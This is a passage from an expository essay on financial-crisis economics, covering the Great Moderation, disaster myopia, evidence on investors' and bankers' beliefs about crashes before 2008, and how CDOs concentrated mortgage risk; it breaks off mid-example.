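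The years after 1947 contain no depression, however, so the formula gives the cost of ordinary recessions. If there were also a 2 percent chance each year that consumption would be a quarter below its trend, a person with a risk aversion of 1 would give up almost 0.6 percent of consumption to remove that danger, more than ten times Lucas's figure. His small figure therefore depends on the assumption that depressions are no longer a threat, and cannot be used as evidence for that assumption.

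A writer for Time later asked Lucas whether he had changed his mind. Lucas began his reply by suggesting that they wait until the recession or depression had actually arrived. The recession that followed was the worst since the 1930s but much milder than the Great Depression, partly because governments and central banks responded so forcefully. Lucas may have been right in the narrow sense that policymakers could prevent a depression, but they had not prevented a banking crisis.

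Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said in 2002 that complex instruments, such as bundled loans and credit default swaps, had helped create a "far more flexible, efficient, and resilient financial system" (quoted in Bean, 2009, *The Great Moderation, the Great Panic and the Great Contraction*). The idea was that spreading a loss makes it easier to bear. A loss of $5 ruins a bank with $5 of capital, but twenty investors who each lose 25 cents will hardly notice. Charles Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought Greenspan's conclusion had been a natural one. Rajan's 2005 warning about hidden tail risk was unusual in challenging it.

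In practice, much of the risk never left the banks. Their trading desks bought securities that other banks had created, and banks set up separate vehicles to hold loans off their balance sheets. Banks had promised credit to many of these vehicles, so when the vehicles could no longer borrow elsewhere, the loans in effect came back to the banks.

The losses also came at the same time. Bean suspects that the managers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, expected to borrow from other banks if investors stopped buying its short-term debt. In August 2007 both sources of money failed. If two sources each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the same fear causes both to fail, this will happen about once in 100 years.

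### Borio and White's warning

At the same Jackson Hole conference in 2003, Borio and White of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, argued that calm could hide a growing danger. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), they accepted that the moderation was real and that low inflation was good for growth. But they pointed out that since the 1980s the swings in share and property prices had become larger, and banking crises more frequent and more severe. Japan, Finland, Norway, Sweden and several East Asian countries had all grown quickly and steadily for years before their crises, so the volatility of their output would have been most reassuring just before the trouble began.

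Claudio Borio and William White thought that success against inflation might be contributing to larger financial booms and busts. After governments lifted many restrictions on banks, rising property or share prices could bring a surge of lending that pushed those prices up further. In earlier decades, central banks had usually ended expansions by raising interest rates when inflation rose. A central bank that has convinced everyone it will keep inflation low may see no reason to act, because consumer prices stay steady while debts grow. The boom can then last longer and end in a worse bust. Their account is close to Minsky's, whose work they cite, but it gives monetary policy a larger role.

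They supported it with a simple warning system, which gave a signal when private credit was at least 4 percentage points of GDP above its trend and inflation-adjusted share prices were at least 60 percent above theirs. They used data on 20 industrial countries from 1974 to 1999, which included 15 banking crises, and calculated each trend using only figures available at the time. The signal came three to five years before almost three-quarters of the crises, and was false only 1 percent of the time. Fifteen crises is a small sample, though, and a rule that fits past crises well often does worse on new ones.

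Borio and White also worried about house prices. In their data, the chance that house prices would peak within any two-year period was 17 percent, but it was 61 percent in the two years after a peak in share prices. Share prices had peaked around 2000, yet house prices were still rising in 2003. Central banks had cut interest rates to soften the downturn, and households had responded by borrowing more, which would leave many of them overextended if house prices weakened.

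Borio and White warned of the right danger several years early, but they gave no date or estimate of the losses, and they offered their theory only as a reasonable one that deserved more study. A policymaker in 2003 could not have known that they were right. More evidence of calm could not have settled their disagreement with the optimists, because both sides accepted the same facts about output and inflation.

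### Ten calm years in a risk model

A bank could act as if the economy had become safer even if no one there believed it. Banks estimated their value at risk from past data, so if the data covered only calm years, the estimates implied that calm was normal. Haldane compared British data for 1998 to 2007 with records that begin in 1857 for the economy and around 1700 for share and bond prices.

| British data | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 | Standard deviation, long run |
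|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (percent a year) | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate (percent) | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Inflation (percent a year) | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth (percent a year) | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Share prices (monthly change, percent) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Government bond yield (monthly change, points) | 0.185 | 0.184 |

The economy was four to twelve times as volatile over the long run as in the calm decade, but share prices and bond yields were just as volatile in that decade as in the previous three centuries. For shares and bonds, the decade differed only in having no extreme months. Kurtosis, which is high when rare, very large moves account for much of the variation, was 16 times as high for shares over the long run and 10 times as high for bond yields. This is why the underpricing in Haldane's insurance exercise was greatest for the rarest losses.

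In another of Haldane's examples, an investor in June 2007 sells five years of insurance against a fall of more than 40 percent in the FTSE 100 index of British shares. By early 2009, getting rid of the risk would have cost about 60 times what the investor had received for taking it. Haldane attributed roughly half of that loss to misjudging the odds at the start. The same problem affected banks' measures of their own risk. When he added the crisis months to the data on British banks' share prices, the banks' value at risk rose by almost 60 percent on average.

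The long record is not a perfect guide either. It includes two world wars, and a banker in 2007 could reasonably have doubted that the crash of 1720 was relevant. Some of the recent calm also came from how output was measured. Alan Budd, a British economist, told the Jackson Hole conference that Britain's statisticians had begun to smooth their GDP figures. The objections to the long record might justify a once-in-25-years stress somewhat milder than the 3.8 percent fall in output it implies, but hardly one as mild as 1.4 percent.

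Output was exceptionally calm from 1998 to 2007, but the absence of extreme stock market crashes in that decade was fairly typical and should not have reassured anyone. The three worst months for British shares were two in 1720 and one in 1987, so more than 90% of ten-year periods since 1700 contain none of them.

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Bean cites a calculation that puts a 25-standard-deviation loss at about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Haldane concluded that the model was wrong.

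A loss can appear to be a 25-standard-deviation event without a huge error in the estimated standard deviation. If an investment's daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 percent during a calm period, a one-day loss of 5 percent is a 25-standard-deviation event. If the true standard deviation is 1.25 percent, the same loss is only 4 standard deviations, and losses of that size are much more common in real markets than the bell curve implies.

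### What twenty quiet years can show

Twenty years of data contain 80 quarters. If quarterly growth rates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, 80 of them are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 8 percent in a typical sample, so a fall by half is far too large to be a sampling error. But 20 years can easily pass without a once-in-25-years shock, even if such shocks are as likely as before. The optimists therefore had strong evidence that ordinary fluctuations had become smaller, but very little evidence that crises had become rarer.

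In the Kansas City Fed's record of the 2003 debate, the economist Martin Feldstein objected that the variance of quarterly growth did not measure the chance of a really deep recession. He thought that chance had also fallen, because a central bank that kept inflation low would not need to cause a deep recession to bring it back down. This reasoning was sound for recessions caused by fighting inflation, but it did not cover one that started in the banks.

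Before 2007, the financial scares of the period could reasonably be interpreted in two ways. Stock markets crashed in 1987, several Asian countries had banking crises in 1997, Long-Term Capital Management failed in 1998, and technology share prices collapsed in 2000. The US economy came through all of this with only mild recessions. Bernanke cited the crises of the 1990s as evidence that the world had not simply become more peaceful, which made better policy a more likely cause of the calm. Borio and White saw repeated crises as a sign that finance was becoming less stable.

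Stable output can also make banks less safe, since their leverage tends to rise as measured risk falls. By 2006 the prices of options on US shares and government bonds implied that investors expected unusually small price movements. Bean suggests that they assumed the future would resemble the recent past, or had too much faith in policymakers. Many investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates quickly if share prices fell, an expectation they nicknamed the "Greenspan put" after the put option, which protects its owner against falling prices. Even a correct belief that central banks could stabilise output may therefore have encouraged more leverage.

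In July 2007 the Federal Reserve put unexpected losses connected with risky US mortgages at around $50 billion. Two years later, the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks and other financial firms in the United States, Europe and Japan would have to write off $4.1 trillion on assets of all kinds.

### Whether the calm came back

The economist Todd Clark found that US economic volatility rose after 2007, but his updated figures, which Hakkio reported in November 2013, had mostly returned to the levels of the Great Moderation. Stock and Watson concluded in 2012 that the recession had been so severe because familiar kinds of shocks had been unusually large, and that the economy still worked in much the same way. Hakkio took this to mean that the crisis had only interrupted the Great Moderation.

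If so, the optimists were right that something lasting had changed, but the change did not prevent a crisis. However, the finding that the disturbances were large has the same weakness as the earlier finding that they were small. If banks' leverage turns modest mortgage losses into a panic, a model that leaves out leverage will record a large outside disturbance.

The calm did not last through the 2020s. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic caused the steepest fall in US output since quarterly records began in 1947, and in 2022 US consumer prices rose by about 9 percent in a year, the most in four decades. We can learn little about structure or policy from the fall in output, since any economy would shrink if people had to stay at home. The inflation is harder to reconcile with Bernanke's confidence that policymakers "will not forget the lessons of the 1970s". However, it came down again without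 a deep recession, so it was not simply a repeat of the 1970s.

Bank failures and falls in output again did not coincide. No wave of bank failures followed the collapse in output in 2020, when governments and central banks provided enormous support. The run on Silicon Valley Bank came in 2023, while the US economy was growing steadily.

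## Does fear of a crisis fade with time?

Fading fear alone does not prove disaster myopia, because fear that began too high could fade for decades and still be excessive. Beliefs are hard to observe, so most researchers have instead studied what people and banks do with their money after bad times.

### Investors who lived through a crash

"Depression babies" is an American name for people who lived through the 1930s and avoided shares ever after. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested whether such people exist, using surveys of US households' finances from 1964 to 2007. For each household, they averaged the yearly returns on US shares since its head was born, weighting each year by how long ago it was. Households whose heads had lived through higher average returns were more willing to take financial risk, were more likely to own shares, and invested more of their liquid wealth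 in them.

Age alone cannot explain this. In the 1960s, older Americans remembered the Depression, while younger ones had known mostly good markets. By the early 1980s, the young had seen mostly poor returns, but older people could also remember better times. The gap in share ownership between old and young moved with the gap in the returns they had experienced. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel also compared households in the same year, when all of them could look up the same market history, which a careful learner would use in full regardless of birth year.

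US shares lost about 36 percent after inflation in the crash year of 2008, compared with a gain of 8.2 percent in an average year. Malmendier and Nagel calculate that this should lower share ownership among 30-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent, and among 60-year-olds by about 3 points. In a 30-year-old's lifetime average of returns, 2008 has a weight of 6.7 percent. The weight falls to 3.8 percent when that person is 40 and 1.7 percent at 60. Most of the effect has faded by then, but 2008 still counts as much as it would in a plain average over 60 years.

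The study does not establish whether people who lived through bad markets expect more losses or simply dislike risk more. The published version of *Depression Babies* adds that they are more pessimistic about future share returns, so beliefs are probably part of the explanation. A bigger limitation is that the study measures how households react to good and bad returns in general, not how likely lenders think a rare shock is. The lessons were also narrow, since poor returns on shares did not put people off bonds, or vice versa. If bankers are similar, remembering Mexico's default probably would not have made them more careful with American mortgages.

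### Banks with bad years behind them

A bank can lose the lessons of a crisis when staff leave, even if those people still remember them. Berger and Udell (2003), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, describe how this might happen. After a wave of bad loans, the loan officers who made them know which borrowers failed and which contract terms limited the damage. Over the following years, some of these officers retire or are promoted, new ones arrive who have never seen a bad year, and those who remain get out of practice. The bank's internal reviewers judge officers largely by their problem loans, so they have little evidence in good years, when few loans go bad.

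Allen Berger and Gregory Udell hypothesized that a bank's lending grows faster and its standards slip as its last bust recedes, and they concluded that data on US banks from 1980 to 2000 supported this. They dated each bank's last bust to the year in the previous ten when its allowance for loan losses was largest relative to its loans. Their data included more than 200,000 observations of banks' loan growth, over 2 million interest premiums on individual loans, and some 2,000 survey answers from bank managers. Some tests removed effects common to all banks in a given year, so that a general boom could not produce the result.

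However, the hypothesis is about skill more than fear. A loan officer who can no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones will make worse loans even if they think a crisis is just as likely as before. The measure also goes back only ten years, so the test covers ordinary lending cycles but not the decades between major shocks.

A near-failure may keep a bank cautious for many years. In *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, Bouwman and Malmendier (2015) used US data from 1984 to 2010 to study banks that had survived a period with too little capital. These banks tended to hold more equity afterwards, and 10 to 25 years later they had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings. But banks that nearly failed and kept taking large risks were more likely to disappear from the data, which may partly explain why the survivors look cautious.

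Christa Bouwman and Malmendier also found that banks that had seen many other banks fail went on to take more risk. This is hard to explain if people judge risk by how easily examples come to mind, since a banker should easily recall a rival's collapse. Perhaps the survivors concluded that they were better than the banks that failed.

Banks do not always become more cautious after a crisis of their own. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, compared the performance of US banks' shares after Russia's default in 1998 with their performance from July 2007 to December 2008. The banks that suffered most in 1998 did worse than others in the later crisis, although they should have done better if banks learn from bad experiences. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost a further 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. Banks with a 1998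 return one standard deviation lower were 5 percentage points more likely to fail, when the average chance of failure was 7.5 percent.

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain why some banks did badly in both. Those banks had relied more on short-term borrowing, had higher leverage and had grown faster. Some bankers had not forgotten 1998. In March 2008, six months before the firm failed, the *New York Times* quoted Lehman's chief executive, who had run it through both crises, as saying "We learned a ton in '98". A Goldman Sachs executive who worried about a repeat of 1998 got permission in 2004 to lengthen the terms of the bank's borrowing.

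The comparison shows that the memory of a recent crisis was not enough to change how the most exposed banks made their money. Because it only compares banks with each other, it cannot show whether the whole industry became more or less careful after 1998.

### Risk-taking and forecasts around 2008

Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, set out to test disaster myopia directly. They used data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009, and measured each bank's risk as follows:

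risk = liquid assets ÷ (total liabilities − short-term funding)

By this measure, risk-taking increased from the middle of the decade until 2007 and then fell. A bank's risk in one year was closely related to its risk the year before. In the simplest version of the test, one extra point of risk in 2006 was associated with 0.86 extra points in 2007. Camille Cornand and Céline Gimet conclude that banks showed disaster myopia before the crisis.

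Their evidence does not support such a definite conclusion. Banks' balance sheets change slowly for many reasons, so their risk in one year will resemble their risk the year before, whether or not anyone is forgetting past crises. Minsky's theory and moral hazard also predict that risk-taking rises before a crisis and falls after it. In addition, the data include only one crisis.

The measure is also doubtful. Suppose a bank has $100 of liabilities, $60 of them short-term, and $20 of liquid assets, which it can sell quickly. The measure divides the liquid assets by the $40 of long-term liabilities, which gives a risk of 0.5. If the bank replaces $10 of long-term debt with short-term debt, the figure rises to 0.67, as it should. But if the bank instead increases its liquid assets to $30, the figure rises to 0.75, although the bank could now survive a larger run.

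Antonio Falato and Jasmine Xiao's *Expectations and Credit Slumps* (2022) uses a more direct measure of banks' beliefs. The Federal Reserve regularly surveys senior loan officers at up to 80 large US banks and 24 branches of foreign ones, and since 2004 it has also asked whether they expect more or fewer late and unpaid loans in the coming year. Falato and Xiao compared the answers from 2005 to 2020 with what then happened at each bank. A bank that was too gloomy one year tended to be too gloomy in the next two as well. Between 2010 and 2020, banks that had been too gloomy two years earlier also lent less, even after the researchers allowed for weak demand and tighter regulation.

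So banks remained too pessimistic for years after the crisis and regained confidence only gradually. This fits the early part of the disaster myopia story, when fear is strongest just after a shock. It provides little evidence about the later part, because the survey covers only about three years before the crisis. Loan officers must also assume in their answers that the economy will develop as most forecasters expect, which rules out a shock. Some of the persistence may come from banks' habits in answering surveys, since officers who always choose "deteriorate somewhat" will be wrong in the same direction year after year.

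### Investors who expect too many crashes

When researchers ask people directly how likely a disaster is, the answers are usually far too high. Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has surveyed individual and institutional investors in the United States. Among other things, he asks them for the probability of a crash within six months like that of October 28, 1929, when share prices fell 12.8 percent in a day, or October 19, 1987, when they fell 22.6 percent.

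Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016), in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, analysed 26 years of investors' estimates of the chance of a stock market crash within six months. The median estimate was 10 percent, according to *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, while the record from 1929 to 1988 implied only 1.7 percent. The average estimate was 19 percent, as Chicago Booth's *Why You’re Wrong about a Future Stock Market Collapse* reports. A 10 percent chance every six months would mean a crash about once in five years, compared with about once in 29 years at 1.7 percent.

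The historical figure is based on two crashes in 120 half-years, too few for a precise estimate. But even the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, about 6 percent, is well below the typical investor's answer.

William Goetzmann and colleagues found good evidence for the availability heuristic, though here it made people too fearful. Investors gave higher probabilities of a crash after market falls that the financial press had made prominent, and also after earthquakes. Earthquakes give little reason to expect a stock market crash, so someone who only counted past crashes would have ignored them. In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, the same three economists used a language model to measure the emotion in investors' written explanations, and found that the excess fear was associated with strongly negative feelings.

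If bankers think like other investors, these surveys are a serious problem for the disaster myopia hypothesis. Fear may well have faded after 1987, but an estimate of 10 percent would have to fall by more than four-fifths before it was too low. If the perceived probability halved every eight quiet years, as in the earlier example, this would take about 20 years, and any alarming news would interrupt the decline.

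Cornand, who found disaster myopia among banks in 2011, later helped produce some of the strongest evidence that people overestimate how often disasters occur. *Can Information Shape Macroeconomic Disaster Risk Perception and Stimulate Investment?*, a 2025 paper by Corgnet, Cornand and Gandré, reports an experiment that paid participants according to their answers and decisions. Their emlyon business school article, *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*, describes the experiment in more detail. In 2023 and 2024, they asked 590 members of the French public and 346 finance experts how often economic disasters occur, defining a disaster as a deep, lasting fall in GDP of more than 10 percent. The public's average estimate was 21.8 percent a year and the experts' was 15 percent, while the true rate in records for 42 countries from 1870 to 2021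 was 3 percent.

Participants who overestimated the danger also invested too little in a risky asset whose losses depended on a disaster. After learning that there had been three disasters in 100 observations, both groups lowered their estimates and invested more. Members of the public lowered their estimates less if they also read about the Greek debt crisis and the pandemic's effects in Britain and Spain.

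Averages can exaggerate this kind of error, because a guess about a 3 percent risk can be too low by at most 3 points but too high by as much as 97. If nine people correctly answer 3 percent and one guesses 50, the average is 7.7 percent. The experiment also took place only three or four years after the pandemic began, when Cornand and Gimet's own version of the theory would predict excessive fear. In that version, adapted from later work by Herring, the perceived probability jumps above the true one after a crisis and falls below it only after a long calm. Repeating the experiment after 20 quiet years would be a better test.

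High estimates of the risk of a crisis may also make little difference to what people do. Bennani, Berlin and Gandré (2026), in *Extreme macroeconomic risk, personal expectations and financial decisions*, surveyed households in five European countries. They expected extreme economic events to happen often, and personal experience influenced their answers. But small differences in these expectations had no consistent effect of their own on households' plans to save, invest or borrow.

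### Lenders close to a disaster

Professional lenders overreact too, at least briefly. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, a 2026 study by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, examined loans that groups of banks made to US companies between 1987 and 2017. It looked at 40 natural disasters that each caused more than $1 billion of damage, and at companies with most of their sales in neighbouring counties that the disasters had missed. A hurricane that hits one county does not noticeably change the odds of one hitting the county next door in later years, so lenders had no good reason to charge these companies more.

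They did so anyway, and the interest margin was 0.13 percentage points higher than for companies further away, an increase of about 6 percent. On a loan of $100 million, that is $130,000 a year. The difference appeared only after the disaster and faded within a year. It was larger when the disaster received more news coverage and when the loan officer lived in the affected state, both of which fit the availability heuristic. It was smaller when more banks shared the loan, so group decisions may reduce the bias.

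Qianqian Huang and colleagues considered other explanations, such as damage to the companies' customers or withdrawals from the banks, and found no support for them. The study is perhaps the clearest evidence that vivid events influence what banks charge and that the influence wears off. But it compares companies near a disaster with companies far from one, so it can't show that banks eventually charge too little for disaster risk. If they were undercharging both groups, the comparison would not reveal it.

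The effect also fades much faster than it did among Malmendier and Nagel's households. One likely reason is that the lenders had only been near a disaster, and most had lost nothing. Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which a lender's own encounter with a bankruptcy, or a loan officer's experience of a housing boom, affected later lending.

### Risks described and risks experienced

A finding from psychology might explain why people overestimate the chance of a crash in surveys while banks seem to neglect it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev found that people who read a description of a gamble's odds tended to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it was, while people who learned about the gamble by drawing outcomes one at a time tended to choose as if it were less likely.

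Part of the reason is that a few draws, like a few quiet years, often contain no rare outcome. People also give more weight to their latest draws, which usually don't include one.

If this applies to finance, both kinds of evidence are right. Shiller's question describes a crash and names two famous examples, so investors give the danger of a crash too much weight. Bankers learn about their loans from one uneventful year after another, so they give the same danger too little weight. The same banker could make both mistakes, telling a survey that a crash is likely and then approving a loan as if a crash were impossible.

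This attractive explanation does not fit the details well. In the psychologists' experiments, people who read a description knew the true odds and still gave the rare outcome too much weight. Investors in the surveys did not know the odds and guessed too high. When Brice Corgnet and colleagues told participants the true rate, fear fell instead of rising.

*Description and experience* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2016) tested the idea on a simulated stock market. In the first experiment, 200 people, with an average age of 25, each received a pretend portfolio of €100, which they divided each month between a savings account and a fund that followed Spanish share prices from 1999 to 2013. Some invested through the crash of 1999 to 2002, and some started just after it. Others joined in late 2007, after seeing a graph of earlier prices that either included the first crash or left it out. A second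 experiment, with 161 people, swapped price rises and falls, so that the crash became a boom. The table gives the average share of the portfolio in the fund during the final six years, when all four groups were investing.

| How participants learned about the past | First event included | First event left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, by investing through the period | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Crash, from a graph | 37.1% | 38.1% |
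| Boom, by investing through the period | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| Boom, from a graph | 29.3% | 27.3% |

Seeing the crash on a graph made almost no difference to risk-taking. Investing through it lowered risk-taking by 4.5 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 1.7, so the drop could be due to chance. Investing through the boom had a larger and clearer effect, of 8.7 points. This supports Malmendier and Nagel's view that experience matters more than records, and it may help explain why bankers in the 1970s could know about the defaults of the 1930s yet give them so little weight.

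In the experiment, people who learned by investing took less risk than those who saw a graph, even when they had missed the first crash. This goes against the simple version of the gap between description and experience, in which experience makes people neglect rare losses and so take more risk. Tomás Lejarraga and colleagues think that watching prices fall in many ordinary months had made the investors more averse to risk, and a third experiment suggested that differences in wealth were not the cause. They also warn that markets differ from simple gambles, because it is hard to say what counts as a rare event in a series of prices, and each month's price depends on the last.

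The gap therefore explains why reading about an old crisis is a poor substitute for living through one, but it does not fully reconcile the surveys with disaster myopia. Attention is a simpler explanation. The threshold heuristic concerns dangers that people have stopped thinking about, but a survey question about crashes makes people think about them. A loan officer in a calm year may go months without anybody raising the subject. A person can give a high answer to Shiller's question and still not think about a crash at work. The answers do have some connection with behaviour, since Goetzmann and colleagues found that investors put less money into mutual funds when they thought a crash more likely. To find out whether lenders' fear falls too low, researchers would need to know what lenders themselves thought during a long calm, preferably from records they made before anyone knew how it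 would end.

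## What did bankers believe before 2008?

Bankers' decisions about their own money may be the best record of what they believed before 2008. A forecast written at work can reflect what the job rewards, but a banker who buys a house or keeps shares bears most of any loss. Bankers who expected a crash should have sold, or at least stopped buying. If bankers kept buying, they were probably as optimistic in private as they were at work.

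This test is much better at detecting fear of a likely crash than of an unlikely one. Suppose a manager could buy a second home for $1 million, and a crash would cut its value by 30 percent. A manager who is sure that a crash will come within three years would expect to lose $300,000 by buying. A manager who puts the chance at 4 percent a year would expect to lose an average of $12,000 a year, which many well-paid people would accept for the use of a holiday home. A purchase is therefore strong evidence that the manager wasn't sure a crash was coming, but hardly any evidence that the manager saw no small risk of one.

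### The homes of mortgage managers

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) applied this test to 400 midlevel managers who worked with securitized mortgages, which are home loans that banks pool and sell to investors in slices. They took the names from the registration list of an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006 and used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold.

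They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked at similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages.

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
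| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Price of homes bought in 2004–2006, in years of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The last row compares each group's returns with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the 2005 gap in purchases between managers and analysts is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers could be due to chance, as could the smaller gaps in 2004 and 2006.

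Differences among the managers also count against the idea that they knew housing was overpriced. Those who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than those who bought them, by about 6 percentage points, although the sellers should have known best if the securities were bad. Managers at firms that did badly in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also did worse than those at firms that came through it well. The managers' extra home buying was greater in Southern California than in New York, where prices rose and fell much less.

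Cheng and colleagues considered several other explanations. Bonuses had made the managers richer, but people who expected the bonuses to end should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income, and the managers did not. The managers could also have shifted risk to their lenders by borrowing more, but the typical loan stayed close to 80 percent of the price. The managers did sell slightly more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the difference came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

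Some managers may have bet against housing in ways that do not appear in property records, though such bets were difficult and costly. A more serious limitation is that a manager could have expected many subprime borrowers, who had weak credit records, to default and still thought that a house in a good suburb would keep its value. Even so, the typical manager is unlikely to have expected a national crash.

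### What chief executives kept and what they cashed out

Chief executives had far more to lose. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 chief executives of large US banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in their bank worth $35.6 million, and the typical holding was about eight times annual pay. Richard Fuld of Lehman held $911.5 million, and James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion.

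Over the next two years, more than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price, and found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median loss was $5.1 million. Company rules typically require chief executives to own shares worth three to five times their salary, but the median holding was more than 25 times salary, so the rules do not explain why they kept their shares.

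Banks whose chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price had lower returns between July 2007 and December 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in that gain went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. If poor incentives had caused the losses, the banks whose chief executives had least at stake should have done worst. Large cash bonuses made no clear difference after adjusting for the bank's size and other characteristics.

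This counts against Rajan's argument that managers hid risks from their investors. It counts less against the argument about government guarantees, because guarantees give a chief executive with many shares the same reason to take risks that other shareholders have. But a chief executive who knew how dangerous the loans were would still have had good reason to sell some of those shares.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argued that some executives had already done so. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from 2000 to 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

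| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |

The executives kept all this money when their firms collapsed. Each team had also sold more shares in the years before the collapse than it held at the end.

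An executive who loses a fortune in a crash may still have had a reason to take the risk. Suppose a strategy adds $5 million a year to an executive's bonuses and share sales, but has a 4 percent chance each year of wiping out $50 million in shares. The average loss is $2 million a year, so the strategy is profitable even for someone who knows the exact odds. In the year of the crash, an outsider would see only the $50 million loss.

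Lucian Bebchuk and his coauthors accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse of 2008, because they would otherwise have sold everything. They agree with Fahlenbrach and Stulz on this point but disagree about whether pay encouraged too much risk. The sums from Bear Stearns and Lehman show that pay could have encouraged it, but not that it did, because both firms failed and executives at sound firms also sell shares to spread their wealth.

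### Lehman's forecasts

Bankers could be optimistic about house prices and still understand what a fall would do. In August 2005, Lehman's analysts published forecasts for a pool of subprime mortgages, which Foote, Gerardi and Willen reproduce in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012).

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 11 percent a year | 15% | 1.4% |
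| Rise by 8 percent a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5 percent a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5 percent a year for three years, then rise by 5 percent a year | 5% | 17.1% |

With these probabilities, the expected loss was 6 percent. By 2012, the forecast loss on similar loans from the second half of 2005 was about 22 percent. The worst case in the table, which Lehman labelled "meltdown", implied a total fall in house prices of about 14 percent, but prices in 20 large US cities fell by more than 30 percent. Foote and colleagues conclude that analysts understood how losses depended on house prices but misjudged how prices would move.

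Lehman's analysts still considered a crash possible, whereas the threshold heuristic predicts that they would have ignored the risk. The 5 percent chance they gave it was not obviously foolish, since US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. The 30 percent chance they gave to growth of at least 8 percent a year is harder to defend. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004.

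Banks that sold mortgage securities also kept many of them, which suggests that Lehman's forecasts were not just sales talk, even though it made money from these securities. By June 2008, mortgage losses had reached $42.9 billion at Citigroup, $38.2 billion at UBS and $37.1 billion at Merrill Lynch. Six of the ten institutions with the largest losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into two of the firm's hedge funds, which reported enormous losses on subprime investments in 2007.

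The optimism also lasted through the first bad news. In each of four reports from December 2006 to March 2007, analysts at JPMorgan saw signs that house prices were stabilizing, and in September they thought prices were near the bottom, but the title of their November report began with "UGLY!" This resembles the theory of neglected risks, in which investors dismiss early bad news as noise.

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from public data. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no experience of mortgages, made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. His firm had noticed that house prices rose by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7 percent a year over the next five years. On those figures, prices in 2005 were about 30 percent above their old trend. Paulson's success shows that investors could find the warning in an ordinary price chart,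 but it proves little about what others should have believed, because we would not have heard of him if prices had kept rising.

### How pooled securities hid a common danger

When borrowers in a mortgage pool default, the lowest-rated slices absorb the losses first. If these slices make up 20 percent of the pool, and lenders recover half of what they are owed on each bad loan, 40 percent of the loans (by value) can end in foreclosure before the top slice loses anything. This protection mostly worked, and investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the top-rated mortgage securities that banks issued in 2006.

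Banks also collected 90 to 100 lower-rated slices from different pools and divided the payments from them into new slices, creating a type of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. About 90 percent of the top-rated slices of such CDOs from 2006 lost money.

A hypothetical example shows how the same method could fail so badly the second time. A CDO holds 100 lower-rated mortgage securities, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 of them default.

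- **If the defaults are unrelated**, about five will occur, and the chance of more than 20 is roughly 1 in 50 million.
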